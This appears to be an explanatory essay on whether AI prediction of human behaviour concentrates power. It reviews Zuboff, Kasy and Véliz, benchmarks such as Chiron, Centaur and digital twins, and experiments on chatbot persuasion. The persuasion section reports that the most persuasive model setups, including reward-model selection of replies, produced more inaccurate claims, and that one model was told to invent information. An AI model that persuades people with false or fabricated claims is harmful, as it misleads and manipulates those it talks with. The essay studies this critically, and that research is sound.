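# Does AI prediction of human behaviour concentrate power faster than law can limit it?

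## How could predicting behaviour become a source of power?

Behavioural prediction means using data to estimate what a person or group will choose, do or answer. Insurers and lenders relied on it long before computers. Today much of it uses machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) describes a platform that predicts clicks on advertisements from a user's history, an employer that predicts from job applications who might join a union, and an army that predicts from a mobile phone's movements whether a bombing target is at home.

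Some scholars and campaigners conclude from such uses that the firms and states with the most behavioural data and the strongest AI models will be able to steer the people whose behaviour they predict, and will gain power from this faster than legislatures can limit it. In the words of the journalist and scholar Courtney Radsch, "behavioral data becomes prediction, prediction becomes manipulation." Radsch (2026) also argues, in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, that no clear restrictions now stop corporations from interfering with people's mental autonomy.

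Influence here means causing a change in what people believe or do. An advertiser who shows running shoes to someone already on the way to buy them has predicted that person's behaviour without influencing it. Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain lasting control over outcomes that many once shared in deciding. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines an extreme case in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP. But a single firm that determined what most of a country read about an election would already hold concentrated power in the ordinary sense.

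### From data to power

Spelled out, the argument is a chain with six links:

1. **Data.** An actor holds records of what people do.
2. **Prediction.** The actor can estimate from those records what people will do, well enough for the estimate to be worth acting on.
3. **A means of acting.** The actor controls something that reaches people, such as a feed, a price, a stream of messages or a police force.
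4. **A change in behaviour.** People then do something that they would not otherwise have done.
5. **A lead over rivals.** Competitors, and the people on the receiving end, cannot do the same or undo it. This is a behavioural prediction advantage.
6. **Weak legal limits.** No law stops the actor in time, or nobody enforces the law that would.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. A research institute may hold excellent records and accurate models but have very little power because it controls no feed, price or police force. A campaign that contacts exactly the voters it meant to contact gains no power if it influences none of them. Two parties that target voters equally well may cancel out each other's gains. And a company that leads its rivals in all this gains little if a regulator can promptly make it stop.

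A long chain is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). This figure is only an illustration, since real links can hold partially, but it shows why a striking result about predictive accuracy is little evidence by itself that the whole chain holds. If a link fails, that rules out only this route to power, because firms and governments can still become dominant through money or force without being especially good at predicting behaviour.

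### Predicting an act and changing it

Popular accounts often skip the difference between predicting behaviour and influencing it. If a voter has backed the same party for thirty years and is certain to do so again, a model can predict her vote almost perfectly. But the prediction gives the party no influence over her, because no leaflet can make her more likely to vote for it.

What the party wants to know is the uplift: the difference that one particular message or action makes to one particular kind of person. In symbols, let Y(1) stand for what a person does after receiving the message and Y(0) for what the same person does without it. For people with characteristics *x*, the uplift is

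τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E means the average over everyone who shares those characteristics. For the loyal voter both terms equal 1 and the uplift is zero. An ordinary forecast, built from records of people whom nobody contacted, estimates only Y(0).

Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. Researchers therefore run randomised experiments, in which chance alone decides who receives the message and who goes into the control group. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so any difference in their outcomes beyond chance variation is due to the message. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two such experiments at community colleges in New York. In the first, half of 25,167 students were randomly assigned to receive extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their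 financial aid applications. By the deadline, 43% of the students sent extra reminders had filed, compared with 37% of the control group.

The difference before rounding is 6.4 percentage points, which is one percentage subtracted from the other. It is also a rise of about 17%, since 6.4 is roughly 17% of 37, and stated that way the same effect sounds almost three times as large. Where outcomes have no natural unit, as with attitudes on a questionnaire, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The New York students were 24 years old on average, with a standard deviation of almost seven years. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a small shift, comparable to making the average student about eight months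 older.

Athey and colleagues also used the experiment to test the common practice of contacting the people with the worst forecasts. Reminding the students least likely to file was a very poor policy, even though the forecasts were good. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing, who presumably meant to file but needed a reminder.

Political campaigns met the same problem early. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe three scores that American campaigns give each citizen. A behaviour score gives the probability that someone will vote or donate, a support score predicts which side the person prefers, and a responsiveness score predicts how the person will react to being contacted. Responsiveness is the same as uplift, and they say it is difficult to predict. They also warn against assuming that people with a support score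 of 50 are undecided. The score means that half of the people who have it back the candidate, and many of them may hold strong views that the model cannot detect.

Anyone who obtains old records can forecast what people will do without intervention. But reliably estimating uplift, the change in behaviour that an intervention causes, usually requires intervening in people's lives at random and observing what happens. A company that can run such trials on its own users every day therefore has an advantage over a buyer of its old data.

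### Ways of acting on a prediction

Persuasion is the most discussed use of a prediction and probably the most demanding, because it works only where the attempt to persuade makes the intended behaviour more likely.

A platform can influence what users choose without trying to change their opinions, because it decides which options they see and in what order. Kasy observes that the software behind social media feeds typically maximises engagement, often by promoting emotionally charged political content.

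Sellers can use predictions to set a different price for each customer. If a customer would pay up to £50 for something priced at £30 for everyone, the customer keeps £20 of benefit. A seller who can predict that limit can charge £49 and take nearly all of the benefit without changing the customer's beliefs or tastes. According to Kasy, gig-work companies do the same with pay, by estimating the least each worker would accept.

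Lastly, predictions can identify people for coercion or exclusion, whether or not they are open to persuasion. A government that wants to strike opposition supporters off the electoral roll could use predictions to find them, even those too loyal to persuade. Kasy, citing press reports, describes military systems that selected individuals in Gaza as targets and predicted when fathers would be at home with their children.

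So the importance of the fourth link, the change in behaviour, varies from case to case. Evidence that messages barely change people's behaviour would count heavily against fears of mass persuasion, but would have almost no bearing on fears about individual pricing or arrest lists.

### Zuboff, Kasy and Véliz

Three writers have done most to frame prediction as a form of power, and they place the power at different points in the chain.

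Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, coined the term "surveillance capitalism" in 2014 and popularised it in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. According to Zuboff (2020), companies record people's experience and use some of the data to improve their services. They process the rest, a "behavioral surplus", into "prediction products" and sell these to business customers on "behavioral futures markets". The first successful product was Google's clickthrough rate, a forecast of how often people will click on an advertisement. Competition then pushed firms to collect more data, and later more kinds of data. Firms eventually found that the surest way to predict an action is to intervene and bring it about, which Zuboff calls "economies of action". In the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff described the result as an unprecedented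 concentration of knowledge and of the power that comes with it.

Zuboff's argument depends on that third phase. An advertiser will pay for a forecast that two in every hundred viewers will click, but the forecast leaves each viewer as free as before, so a thriving trade in predictions shows only that they have commercial value. Zuboff has since made a stronger claim. At a Harvard panel that Yoder reported, she said that the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 51% in 2004 to 28% in 2024 while surveillance capitalism spread, and added, "This is causality." Two trends coinciding over twenty years cannot establish causation, given how much else changed. She proposes abolishing the mass extraction of personal data.

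Kasy defines an AI system as one that maximises a measurable objective. Whoever controls the inputs, which Kasy calls the "means of prediction" (data, computing power, expertise and energy), chooses that objective, so Kasy sees the important conflicts as those between groups of people with different interests. In a review of Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, MIT economist David Autor repeats its example of Facebook, whose algorithms maximised engagement and profit, as the company designed them to do.

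Machine learning extracts patterns that hold across many people, so it depends little on any one person's consent. Kasy imagines a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts, using data from volunteers whose identities it fully protects. No volunteer loses any privacy, but the insurer can now turn away everyone likely to have the disease, including people who never shared anything. Economists call such side effects data externalities. Autor (2026) argues that withholding your own data hardly matters, because you are one useful data point for predicting others and a nearly redundant one for predicting yourself. Kasy concludes that individual rights over data cannot prevent this kind of harm, and that the people affected should decide collectively what AI systems maximise.

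Autor finds the reframing almost self-evidently correct but notes that Kasy never fully settles whether it is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. Another review, *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, objects that the book's focus on predictive systems leaves open what happens with AI that generates content or acts by itself. Kasy also mostly takes it for granted that systems will achieve the objectives companies choose for them. A company could set its systems to win votes for a candidate and find that no votes change.

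Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Prophecy* appeared in April 2026, argues that making a forecast is itself an act of power. In a July interview with Lawfare, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences do things instead of describing them. She argued that many predictions are veiled commands. Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts, so when a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors flee and the trouble arrives.

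Véliz's best example is hiring. In a conversation with Caroline Green in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she describes an applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Other employers use much the same software or data, so they reject the applicant too, and the vendor can then cite the applicant's unemployment as proof of accuracy. This way of checking such systems is flawed, because once people use a forecast to decide who gets an opportunity, the outcome no longer tests the forecast.

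Véliz also makes the much stronger claim, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, that when predictions about people grow more accurate, it is because "we are determining what they will do". Her extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. This seems to overreach, because accuracy can also come from knowing people well. A loyal voter, for example, is predictable because of her own settled conviction. Véliz's practical proposal is narrower. She accepts predictions about populations, for public health or supply chains, but objects to predictions that decide an individual's fate. Her remark to Green that such predictions currently face "no liability, no limits, no regulation" is also too strong. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people rights over their data since 2018, though Kasy complains that rights of this kind miss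 the harm.

### The case for small effects

Many political scientists instead expect that media and campaigns usually change few minds. People already have loyalties when they encounter a message, most pay little attention to politics, and rival messages push them in opposite directions. On this view, the fourth link is the weak one, and better prediction mainly helps campaigns waste less money.

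Some of the support comes from insiders who had good reason to boast. David Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Todd Rogers co-founded an institute that tests campaign methods for progressive groups. They judged that data analysis had "not radically transformed" campaigns in the way that television did in the 1960s. Despite sensational reports about consumer data, they found that the most valuable information came from what citizens did and what they told campaigns directly. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could quantify the value that big data had added, he answered "no". Obama had also led Mitt Romney for almost the whole race, according to the same article. This evidence predates conversational AI, so it provides a baseline but cannot establish what current systems can do.

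A small effect can still have large consequences. In an electorate of ten million, a campaign that persuades half of one per cent of voters to switch sides moves 50,000 people and changes the margin by 100,000 votes. Nickerson and Rogers accept that data-driven campaigning can make the difference between winning and losing a close contest. They also describe the parties as locked in an arms race over data. If each side persuades 50,000 voters to switch, the margin stays the same, so a side gains power this way only if the other cannot match it.

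## How accurately can AI predict what people will do?

In public tests, AI usually predicts individuals' behaviour modestly better than chance, and it does better with groups. Firms that log what their users do may have stronger models, but they publish little evidence that would show whether they do. The accuracy needed depends on how a prediction is used. An advertiser choosing among millions of people can profit from forecasts only slightly better than chance because each error costs little, while an employer assessing one applicant needs the forecast to be right about that person.

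### From Facebook Likes to life outcomes

Early work tried to infer people's traits from digital traces, the records they leave when they use online services. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. They condensed the table of who had liked what into 100 numbers per person and fitted simple regressions to them. Given a Democrat and a Republican picked at random, the resulting model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For a gay man and a straight man, it did so 88% of the time.

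Random guessing would score 50% on this test, and a score of 88% does not mean that the model identifies 88% of gay men. Suppose that 5% of men are gay and a government sets its cutoff to flag 80% of them. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, that cutoff also flags about a fifth of straight men, so roughly five in six of the men flagged are straight.

The model did less well on personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlations between predicted and questionnaire scores ran from 0.29 to 0.43. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. If scores are bell-shaped, the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order on a trait with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is about 63% when *r* is 0.4.

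What happens to people over the years proved harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams received nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, among them school grades, eviction and material hardship. Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored the entries by

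R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the real outcome for family *i*, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and only about 0.05 for the other outcomes. Complex machine learning barely beat a regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

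Thousands of facts about each family improved predictions very little over four well-chosen ones. This does not prove that life outcomes are unpredictable, because four thousand families is a small training set by current standards, and surveys taken years apart miss most of what goes on in a household.

### Chiron

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used a language model and far more data. Their model, Chiron, came out in November 2026. They built it by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which means training it further on data they chose. The data include 288,307 records of people and 1.4 million separate answers. Most of the answers come from questionnaires, and the rest from essays, blogs, tweets, Reddit posts and 78 published experiments. They trained the model on three objectives at once.

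The measurement objective teaches the model to estimate 109 psychological characteristics, such as anxiety or conscientiousness. Inside the model, a person's record becomes a long list of numbers, which works like a position in space. For each characteristic *c*, training finds a direction in that space, and the person's score is

s = a·cos(θ) + b.

Here θ is the angle between that direction and this person's difference from the average record, while *a* and *b* set the scale for that characteristic. Training reduces the squared difference between *s* and a reference score, such as the person's questionnaire result. About half of the measurement records are synthetic, because few datasets pair people's writing with test scores.

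To predict individuals, the team hid some of each person's answers and trained the model to give the hidden ones a high probability. Because blogs contain no such answers, the team had another language model extract statements about each author's habits and tastes. The team then withheld a quarter of the statements and turned each of these into a question with four options.

The population objective trains the model to take the scenario of a published experiment and produce a range of answers whose average and spread match those of the real participants. The participants' individual answers were not public, so the team took answers simulated by other language models and edited them until their statistics matched the published ones. The 23,191 "respondents" in this part of the training are therefore invented. Training minimises the combined error L = L(prediction) + 8·L(measurement) + L(population).

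The test of individual prediction covered 4,767 cases in 29 domains, most of them questionnaires. Chiron gave exactly the right answer 50.4% of the time, with each domain counting equally. GPT-6 Sol scored 41.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 40% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 39.3%. The 28.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest of these three. Chiron's gain over GPT-6 Sol is 8.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 21%.

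Ye and colleagues do not report a baseline score for guessing. Random guessing gets 20% on a question with five options and 25% on the blog questions, so it would probably score between 20% and 30% across the benchmark. Always predicting the most common answer can do better. If 40% of respondents tick "agree", predicting "agree" for everyone is right 40% of the time without using any information about the individual. Without that second baseline, nobody can tell how much of the frontier models' 40% score reflects the individual.

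The same doubt applies to Chiron's lead, because training on a questionnaire also teaches a model how people usually answer it. On four questionnaires that the team left out of prediction training, Chiron's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrank to 2.1 percentage points (39.1% against 37.0%). Three of the four had still been used in measurement training. On the fourth, which was used in neither, Chiron scored 34.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0%, which is no real difference.

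More than a third of Chiron's total lead over GPT-6 Sol comes from three domains: the blog questions, Reddit posts with self-esteem labels, and tweets with mental-health labels. In each, Chiron had trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of question or label, and may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the questions or assigned the labels. The frontier models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

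Chiron's estimates of people's characteristics, based on their writing, had an average correlation of 0.390 with the writers' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for the frontier models. A correlation of 0.390 means ranking two random people correctly about 63% of the time. Results varied widely. The correlation was 0.64 for anxiety in texts about Covid-19, where people can state outright how worried they are, but only 0.25 to 0.34 for the Big Five traits of Reddit users. Thirteen years earlier, a simple regression based on Likes had done about as well. The datasets differ too much for a strict comparison, but these results don't suggest a large improvement in inferring personality without testing people directly.

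### Centaur

Most of Chiron's data is what people say about themselves. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) instead uses choices people made in psychological experiments, such as picking repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, takes in the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

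Each model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. On participants kept out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. Converted back to probabilities, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. In logical reasoning, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the training data, the same calculation gives 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama.

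Centaur beat the best specialised model in all but one experiment, a real achievement for a single system. Its critics mainly dispute what it explains. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on theoretical grounds to the idea that Centaur's success at reproducing behaviour indicates that its mechanisms align with those of the human mind. People can exploit a forecast without an explanation, at least while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, a model that has learned regularities without their causes has less basis for its predictions.

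### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses a file on a real person to answer new questions as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins reached a "relative accuracy" of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, object that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much of the test the interviews had already covered.

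Peng and colleagues then ran a larger test using AI twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale's range and scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real answers across people.

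| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers and 73% for a model with no information about the person. The 500 answers improved accuracy by barely more than one percentage point. They helped more with telling people apart, but at a correlation of 0.197, the twins would still rank a random pair of people correctly only about 56% of the time. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, which the researchers suggest may be due to Centaur's older base model or their own formatting.

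The two measures can diverge because a twin can rank people correctly while misjudging their actual scores. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given full information might predict 3 and 5, which is equally far off on average but ranks the two correctly. Ranking is enough for a marketer deciding whom to contact first.

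Twins err partly because they stay close to the average. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they imitated. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each user. For openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.5 on average, but by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open. Most users scored high on openness, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will do well on average. One of the small models did slightly better on this trait without the posts than with them. The sample is small and the models are old, but Peng and colleagues'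 newer twins show the same tendency.

Digital twins also make fewer errors of judgement than people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on classic experiments about such errors. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, five of the models gave refusals in between 0.2% and 9.4% of cases. Seeing a misleading figure normally pulls people's estimates of the number of African countries towards it, but three of the models gave the right number almost every time. Most models reproduced between five and seven of the 16 effects tested. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this weakness may be fading.

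Personal information does help when it closely resembles what the model has to predict. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, predicted how 301 young smokers would rate messages about quitting. With a smoker's profile and seven earlier ratings, the best twins matched 45% to 49% of new ratings exactly on a five-point scale, while models without that history reached at most 39%. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

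κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where *p* is the accuracy and *c* is the agreement that chance alone would produce. For ratings of a message's content, one twin had an accuracy of 0.49 and a kappa of 0.24, which implies a chance level of about 33%. That is well above the 20% that five options suggest, because most smokers gave favourable ratings.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested how well AI could predict whether a person would agree to buy a product at a stated price. With the person's full survey transcript, a small model was right 56% to 57% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 63% when the researchers reduced the transcript to seven answers about thrift and taste in brands and added rules for when each should count. Larger models with the full transcript did no better than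 that. When people were asked the same questions in a later survey, they repeated their own answers 85% of the time. That is a rough ceiling on accuracy, since a model can hardly predict answers that people change for no lasting reason. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, but the best model's accuracy was more than 20 points below that ceiling.

### Why groups are easier

Much of the unpredictability of individuals averages out in a large group. If the forecasts for *n* people have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error in their average has standard deviation σ/√*n*. For example, if 10,000 voters each independently have a 50% chance of turning out, no model can predict whether any one of them will vote better than a coin flip, but total turnout will almost certainly fall between 4,800 and 5,200.

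Peng and colleagues' digital twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which the researchers estimated was about as accurate as polling ten people at random. Adding more twins does not help if they share a bias, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

Chiron's population training addresses this problem, and its results for populations are much stronger than for individuals. Ye and colleagues tested the model on experiments they had held back from training, and it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. For the 25 effects whose sizes they could also compare, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.873. The average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with between 1.25 and 3.9 for the frontier models. The frontier models' errors were so large because their simulated participants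 gave almost identical answers. Researchers calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so a tiny spread makes even a small difference look large.

Predicting the effect of an experiment is closer to estimating uplift than predicting a person's answers is, because it means predicting what a change in conditions would do. A campaign could use a model that does this to discard weak messages before testing the rest on real people. But an error of 0.22 is large when many useful effects are around 0.1, and a campaign can't tell from a group average which people a message would influence.

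### Answers and conduct

Nearly all of these results concern answers to questions, and none of Chiron's 29 domains records a purchase, a vote or a click. People can say they would buy a carton of juice and then not buy it, and a smoker can rate a message "very helpful" and still smoke afterwards. People also give answers that present them favourably, as twins' answers do, and Peng and colleagues found significantly weaker correlations on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Correlations were also lower for political outcomes, which matters for any forecast of votes. Questionnaires can also make a model look better at predicting people than it is, because many items ask nearly the same thing in different words, and predicting one answer from another is much easier than predicting what the person will do.

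Platforms can predict what users will do without giving them a questionnaire. Their sequence models learn to predict a user's next action from past clicks, views and purchases, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system at Meta, with 1.5 trillion parameters, and reports that it improved the company's measures by 12.4% over the previous system in live tests. That figure cannot be converted into the share of individual actions that the model predicts correctly.

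Film ratings give partial evidence of how accurately AI can predict people's behaviour. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an AI twin of each of 500 users of the website MovieLens, using the user's real ratings of up to 250 films. The twins' ratings of other films correlated at 0.349 with the users' own. Adding the user's ratings of those other films to the prompt, except the one being predicted, raised the correlation to 0.406.

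The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the twins' ratings of one film from their ratings of the rest, and applied it to the real users' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.516, enough to order a random pair correctly about two-thirds of the time. The twins' ratings were inaccurate for individuals but reflected how taste in one film goes with taste in another. The real users had unusually full histories, which makes the result look better than it would for typical users. On the other hand, the test assumed that nobody had yet rated the film, whereas a streaming service can usually use other customers' reactions.

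So firms' private models may well be more accurate than the public ones, especially for small acts that users repeat every day. Nobody outside the firms knows by how much, because firms do not publish how accurately their models predict individuals' behaviour on their own logs, compared with a simple baseline. It is also unknown whether models that are good at predicting the next click can predict rare, important decisions, such as changing one's vote or leaving a job. Such decisions provide few examples to learn from, and the Fragile Families result gives some reason to doubt that they can be predicted as well.

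### When people react

A model's predictions can become less accurate once people act on them, because the model was trained on how people behaved beforehand. Suppose a lender finds that people who let their phone batteries run flat repay less often, and starts refusing them loans. Once applicants hear of this, they keep their phones charged, and battery level predicts repayment less well, though nobody has become better at repaying. A forecast can also turn out wrong because someone used it to help. If a model predicts that a student is unlikely to renew her financial aid and her college reminds her, she may renew it. The forecast then counts as an error, although it was useful.

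Reactions can also push accuracy the other way, as with Véliz's job applicant, whom a poor rating keeps out of work.

How strongly people adapt in practice is less clear. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, digital twins were more likely than the people they imitated to choose what they watched in order to influence future recommendations. If that holds more widely, real users resist prediction less than a calculating agent would. They also cannot adapt to a forecast they have never heard of, so its owner has a reason to keep it secret. The accuracy figures for Chiron, Centaur and the twins do not measure any of this, because the people in those tests had no forecast to react to.

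## How persuasive are AI systems once a conversation has begun?

An AI system instructed to argue for a position can change people's opinions considerably in a ten-minute chat. In the largest experiments, such chats raised average agreement with a political statement by roughly 9 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and AI did better than champion debaters. The AI systems didn't need detailed profiles of the people they were persuading. But researchers paid nearly all of the participants, so the results show what happens once someone is reading a chatbot's arguments and replying to them, and are little guide to how often people would do that unpaid.

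The evidence has changed quickly. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the seven suitable studies they could find by May 2025 and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). But seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and most involved GPT-3 or GPT-4.

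### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several of the main experiments since then. In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in Science. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

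A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them 6.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, slightly more than the gain they estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

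The team also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. A second method worked better. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method uses behavioural prediction directly to persuade, and it can work from the conversation alone, without a profile of the person.

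In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the reward model added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models had achieved without it, a gain of about a third. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from about 6 points to 9. Commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained heavily, gained only 0.6 points on average. The abstract's widely quoted figure, a boost of up to 51% from post-training, is therefore a best case and amounts to a few points.

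Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this by 27%, to 10.6 points, while some approaches from psychology did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. With the best combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

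Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims by the models as accurate. For the more persuasive release of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

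The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce 25 in a short chat.

These results are mixed evidence on whether persuasive AI concentrates power. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg stressed that small, freely available models can be tuned to match huge commercial ones, which would spread the ability to persuade widely. But the small Llama model matched only the older release of GPT-4o. The newer release was about three points more persuasive, and only OpenAI knows how it was trained.

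### Against expert humans

The levers study did not compare AI with human persuaders. In a commentary published alongside it, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Lisa Argyle called AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". Six months later, a direct contest between AI and human experts suggested that her assessment was too cautious, at least for text.

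Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired thousands of people with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The conversations were about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they performed relative to AI. The best could win another £1,000.

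| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each debater's and layperson's effect, and none was larger than the AI's.

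The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). So the AI apparently won because it could say much more in the same conversation.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

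The text format favoured AI, and some of the rules added to that advantage. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared paragraphs or start typing before the other person had replied. The result might well be different in speech, because nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second. All the persuaders were strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or a family doctor.

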